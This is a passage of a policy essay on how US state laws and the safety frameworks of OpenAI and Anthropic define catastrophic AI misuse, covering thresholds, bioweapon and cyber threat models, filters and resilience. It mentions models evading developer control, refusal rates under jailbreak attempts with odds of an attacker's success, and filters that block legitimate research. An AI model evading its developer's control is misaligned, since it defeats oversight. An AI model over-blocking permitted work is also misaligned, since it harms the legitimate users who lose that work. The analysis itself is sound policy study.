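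This view can justify putting a mass-casualty attack ahead of fraud, but it does not favour B over A, because both programmes save people from death. It might even favour A if each person's claim depends on the size of their own risk. B lowers each person's yearly chance of death by one in eight million if its benefit is spread across the world's population. HSE treats a yearly risk of one in a million as broadly acceptable, so a reduction that small gives nobody a strong personal claim. If A's 1,000 deaths all occur in a group of a million people, each member's yearly risk is one in 1,000, which is ten times HSE's limit for risks that others impose on the public.

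HSE calls this an equity-based criterion because it gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, regardless of the total benefit to others. A utility-based criterion instead compares costs with benefits. In HSE's view, equity-based limits can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases, while a purely utility-based approach sets no upper limit on the risk a person may have to bear. HSE therefore combines them, with firm limits for the highest risks and mainly cost-benefit comparisons below those limits.

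### What the public prefers

Governments might let the public decide how much extra weight a disaster deserves, but people's answers depend heavily on the question. Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's prediction by asking people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. The researchers counted anyone who chose the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

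Other versions of the question replaced humans with zebras, replaced death with sterility, reminded people of the long-term consequences, or described a wonderful future for humanity if it survived.

| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
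| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was therefore right about most people's first reaction. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, so more thought might change some answers. But the high percentages in the last row show what people think when the future is described as certain to be excellent, which real governments can't promise.

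The results are also compatible with quite strong disaster aversion. If badness grows as deaths to the power p, and p is 1.2, the first 80 percent of deaths still make up more than three quarters of the total badness. The last 20 percent add more badness than the first 80 percent only if p is above about 3.1. Most of the public could therefore agree with a government that values B at 16 times A and still give the answers they gave to the standard question.

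Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) tested the conflict Keeney had identified. They asked whether it is better for one unidentified person in a group of N to die for certain, or for all N to face independent risks of one in N. Each option has one expected death. In a large group, the second has about a 37 percent chance of killing nobody and a 26 percent chance of killing two or more. A majority preferred the certain single death, so they ranked avoiding a larger accident above the kind of equity Keeney described.

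This is direct evidence of disaster aversion, but on a very small scale. The second option would rarely kill more than three or four people, so we can't infer from the result how people would compare 1,000 separate deaths with a small chance of a million. People may also care about more than the death toll. HSE found that gas accidents still caused public concern, particularly when landlords had skipped safety checks to save money, even though they killed only about one person in 1.5 million a year. If blame matters this much, people might want the government to spend more on preventing murders and attacks than on preventing accidents with the same expected toll, which would raise the value of both A and B.

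## What laws and company policies count as catastrophic misuse

Two American states have set a legal threshold for AI catastrophes, and both count only the harm from a single incident. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to companies that develop the most powerful AI models. According to ZwillGen (2025), the largest of these companies must publish a safety framework, update it every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state. The definition of catastrophic risk therefore determines which dangers they must analyse and disclose.

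### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). The harm must arise "from a single incident".

The model must also have behaved in one of a few listed ways. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarises these as helping someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without "meaningful human oversight", and evading its developer's control. Risks from publicly accessible information don't count.

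New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version enacted in December 2025 had a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Lawmakers have since changed the threshold to more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property losses above $1 billion, from a single incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes New York's definition as the same as California's.

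New York also requires companies to report some incidents that are too small to count as catastrophes. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists a loss of control over a model that causes any death or bodily injury, so a single injury can require a report. That rule concerns AI systems that escape control. A customer who used a model to kill 40 people would not have caused a catastrophe as the RAISE Act defines it.

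### What a single-incident test leaves out

Victims who reported AI-related crimes to the FBI in 2025 lost $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. A hundred times as many complaints would have brought the losses to $89 billion, but none of the crimes would have counted as catastrophic under either law, because a single incident would have to cause 25,000 times the average loss to pass the threshold. In Anterola and colleagues' model, nearly three quarters of the cyber damage that AI adds comes from the two lowest attacker tiers, and almost all of that damage would also fall outside the definition.

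According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an earlier draft of SB 53 covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" that caused more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. One gang that committed a million frauds might have met that test, although a million separate fraudsters would not have. The final law has a lower threshold for casualties, but it is narrower in that it no longer mentions schemes.

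The condition about human oversight narrows the definition further. The Binance theft of October 2026 was large enough to meet the financial threshold. But a similar theft might not count if a hacker used a model to commit it and directed the model at every stage, because a human would have been supervising. The law therefore covers attacks by an AI agent acting alone more clearly than crimes in which a person uses AI as a tool.

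A threshold also doesn't measure how far the damage might exceed it. A safety measure that halves a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $2 billion cyberattack saves an average of $1 million a year. A measure that prevented 1 percent of the losses reported to the FBI would save about $209 million, but only the first would reduce a catastrophic risk in the legal sense. If the attack would instead kill a million people, a loss of about $8 trillion at the rate GovAI uses, halving its probability would save an average of $4 billion a year. Focusing on single incidents therefore makes sense if the worst ones are likely enough to be thousands of times larger than the threshold, and much less sense if most would only just exceed it.

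There are practical reasons not to add up small harms. Criminals also use telephones and email for frauds that cost billions of dollars a year, so a threshold for total harm could classify almost any popular communication tool as a catastrophic risk. Fraud is already a crime, and banks can sometimes return the money. A law about catastrophes can reasonably leave fraud to other laws, as long as those laws keep up with its growth.

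### Broader rules in Europe

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers "systemic" risks, some of which need not involve deaths or property damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the code and California's SB 53, covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference. A campaign that slightly misled ten million voters could therefore be a systemic risk under the code but could hardly meet SB 53's test.

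The broader category has affected OpenAI's thresholds less than it might seem, because OpenAI has three tiers of model ability for each of the other categories but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring models after release is often a better defence than testing them beforehand. Monitoring makes some sense for harms that depend on scale, because a test of one conversation can't show how many people a campaign will reach, though it can detect the harm only after it has begun.

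American states have mostly dealt with widespread smaller harms separately from catastrophic ones. ZwillGen describes 2025 proposals on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. These focus more on harm to a product's users, or to people affected by its decisions, than on crimes people commit with it.

### How large a disaster the companies mean

The AI companies' policies set higher thresholds than the states' laws do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The table applies this definition and the states' size threshold to past events, whether or not AI played a part.

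| Event | Harm | Above the states' threshold? | "Severe harm" for OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 deaths, 17 others ill | No | No |
| Tokyo subway attack, 1995 | 14 deaths, more than 6,000 injured | Yes, if at least 37 of the injuries were serious | Only if thousands of the injuries were grave |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Billions of dollars | Yes | No |
| Bybit theft, 2025 | $1.5 billion | Yes | No |
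| 9/11 attacks | 2,749 deaths in New York | Yes | Yes |
| All losses reported to the FBI, 2025 | $20.9 billion in about a million complaints | No | No |

OpenAI's definition doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so a sufficiently large rise in cybercrime could in principle qualify. However, OpenAI tracks a risk under this framework only if it meets five criteria. One is that the harm is new, meaning it would not have been possible with the tools of 2021 at the same scale, at the same cost, or for the same attacker. Another is that people feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to remedy it. Frauds that accumulate over a year fit that criterion badly.

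Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and gives no number of deaths or dollars. Anthropic handles the states' definitions in separate compliance documents. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July 2026 version of the policy as current on 2 December.

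Both companies deal with smaller harms through other rules. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Anthropic relies on its usage policy and research on AI's effects on society. The companies therefore ban a fraudster's account under different rules from those they use to delay a dangerous model's release.

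### Thresholds for novices and for capable teams

For biological and chemical weapons, each company has one threshold for people with basic training and another for more capable attackers.

| Threshold | Whom the model would help | To do what | What the company plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | People with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Safeguards against misuse before release, and strong security |
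| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model does all the work itself | Create a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human help | Stop development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Filters, access controls, tests of its safeguards, and security |
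| Anthropic, novel weapons | Well-resourced teams | Develop weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more | The same protections for more uses, and advice to governments on early detection |

"Novice" is slightly misleading for the first group, because OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which excludes most people. Anthropic's capable team would have millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading universities, but none of the few hundred or so specialists, one of whom it would otherwise have to recruit.

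The thresholds for experts cover only new weapons, so they exclude major help with known ones. Suppose a model raised a trained biologist's chance of making a known pathogen from 27 to 73 percent but hardly helped anyone less qualified, as could happen with a difficult task. The model would meet neither of OpenAI's thresholds for biology, since novices would still fail and the pathogen would not be new. OpenAI's compliance framework puts minor help for experts in the lowest tier and has no tier for giving them major help with known weapons.

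Under OpenAI's cyber thresholds, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI's concern at this level is partly that more attacks of existing kinds would add up to greater total harm. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI fears that one person acting alone could use such a model to cause a catastrophe.

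### What happened when a model reached the highest level

OpenAI has applied its Critical threshold once. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached the cyber threshold. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

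The highest cyber threshold led to stronger safeguards, limited access and a delay of a few weeks. OpenAI initially restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In tests where people tried to get around the rules on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

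If each forbidden request had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer in eight tries. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses filters and watches for suspicious accounts. But the example shows why a high refusal rate deters casual attackers more than persistent ones. OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" its framework, so these thresholds may change.

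Anthropic's thresholds also bind the company less firmly than they once did. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would determine the pace of development.

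### The lone virus terrorist

*The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, February 2026) argues that AI safety work concentrates too much on one person who wants to release a virus. This focus appears in companies' public statements. War on the Rocks (2026) reports that when Anthropic adopted its strictest protections in 2025, it said it could not rule out "uplifting a novice terrorist" like Timothy McVeigh, whose 1995 truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City.

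Hersman and Nelson object to the choice of weapon as well as the choice of attacker. Making sarin or an improvised bomb involves different steps from making a virus, so a test about viruses can't show how much a model helps with chemical weapons or bombs. They criticize some companies for publishing pandemic tests without saying whether the same models could help with chemical or explosive attacks. Someone who asks about a chemical weapon today may also be "rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow", so a company that looks only for signs of pandemic plans could miss an early warning.

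OpenAI's framework is a clear example of what they criticise. OpenAI protects against both chemical and biological weapons, but it prioritises biological tests because biological weapons could do more harm, and it uses the results as indicators for both. This is a reasonable way to divide a limited testing budget if only the worst case matters, but a poor way to find out whether a model would help someone make sarin. Aum Shinrikyo killed people with sarin but not with its biological weapons.

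The criticism applies less well to Anthropic. In March 2025, almost a year before the article, it added a threshold for moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and its current policy has one for well-resourced teams. In June 2026 it published a test in which chemists with doctorates planned weapons. These steps weren't direct replies to Hersman and Nelson, but they show that at least one company had considered more than the lone novice. Recorded misuse is another reason to look beyond novices. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). That wording leaves open whether the scientists intended harm.

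Governments have classified intelligence about who wants such weapons, and AI companies have data on suspicious users, but neither sees the other's information. Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which people with security clearances combine the two. This would help most with organised groups and states, which intelligence agencies already watch, and less with a loner whom nobody has noticed.

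### Limits on access

Restrictions on models and materials work best against large numbers of weak attackers. A filter adds a step that many novices will fail, and a company can apply it to millions of users at little extra cost per user. But most of its mistakes will affect innocent people. If a million people ask a model about biology and ten of them intend harm, a filter that stops nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the others will block about 10,000 legitimate users.

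*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of blocks on biology requests by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms. It still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. Most biologists therefore benefited, but the remaining blocks affected the specialists best placed to develop vaccines and antidotes. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safety checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and tasks that seem unrelated to security.

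Anthropic's policy allows exemptions for trusted users, which reduces this drawback but weakens protection against capable insiders. A government scientist like Bruce Ivins, the alleged anthrax mailer, would probably have qualified for one.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA adds a similar barrier outside the AI model. Sellers check whether an order contains dangerous sequences and whether the customer has a good reason to want them. Members of the industry's main screening group account for about 80 percent of the world market, so as many as one order in five may go unscreened. An attacker who knows which sellers don't screen can use one of them, so voluntary screening mainly stops people who know little about the market. Hart reports that the heads of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, have asked the US Congress for binding rules on sellers. Such rules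 would close the easiest way around screening in the United States, but not abroad.

### Intelligence work and checks on insiders

A wealthy group can get around many access limits by hiring experts, setting up a front company or running its own AI model. Montague argues for intelligence gathering because such a group would need a large testing programme. Intelligence agencies can closely investigate a few organisations, but not millions of novices.

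This approach depends on learning what the groups want. CGSR (2026), a workshop report from a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, says the intentions of America's adversaries are poorly understood. It finds no good explanation for the near-total absence of biological attacks by armies and terrorists, and leaves open whether those intentions are "secrets or mysteries". Spies can uncover a secret, such as an existing plan, but not a mystery, such as a decision that a group's leaders have not yet made.

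Insider checks apply to people who already have access, such as staff at a pathogen laboratory or an AI company. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, it decided that its security standard for the novice threshold need not cover sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and that a trick that defeated the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft, so it judged that the few employees capable of stealing the model did not significantly affect the risk.

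This is the same reasoning as multiplying the number of attackers by each one's chance of success. It works if the thief keeps the model but fails if the thief publishes it, because one employee could give everyone an unprotected copy. For a future AI able to automate much of scientific research, Anthropic recommends that companies protect against malicious insiders, including the chief executive. These protections would take time and reduce employees' privacy, but they would affect far fewer people than a filter on every customer.

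### Resilience

Some measures reduce the damage from an attack no matter who carries it out. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, finds that health systems often detect outbreaks only after they have begun to spread. It suggests testing wastewater and air for pathogens, and sequencing the genetic material in samples, so that governments can respond sooner. Repairing software flaws has a similar effect. The fixes to PHP in October 2026 protected websites from both teenagers with borrowed tools and state hackers.

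Because resilience works against every class of attacker, a government can invest in it without first deciding whether novices or experts are the greater danger. Early detection of an outbreak would also help with natural diseases and laboratory accidents, so the investment would be useful even if no attack came. Resilience also doesn't require scientists to give up their research, whereas the Belfer Center warns that excessive regulation could slow progress in medicine and AI. But detection works only after an attack has begun, and it would not help the people already infected. It also can't replace separate protection against fraud, such as a bank's delay on unusual payments, because a system built to detect epidemics would not stop a million small thefts.
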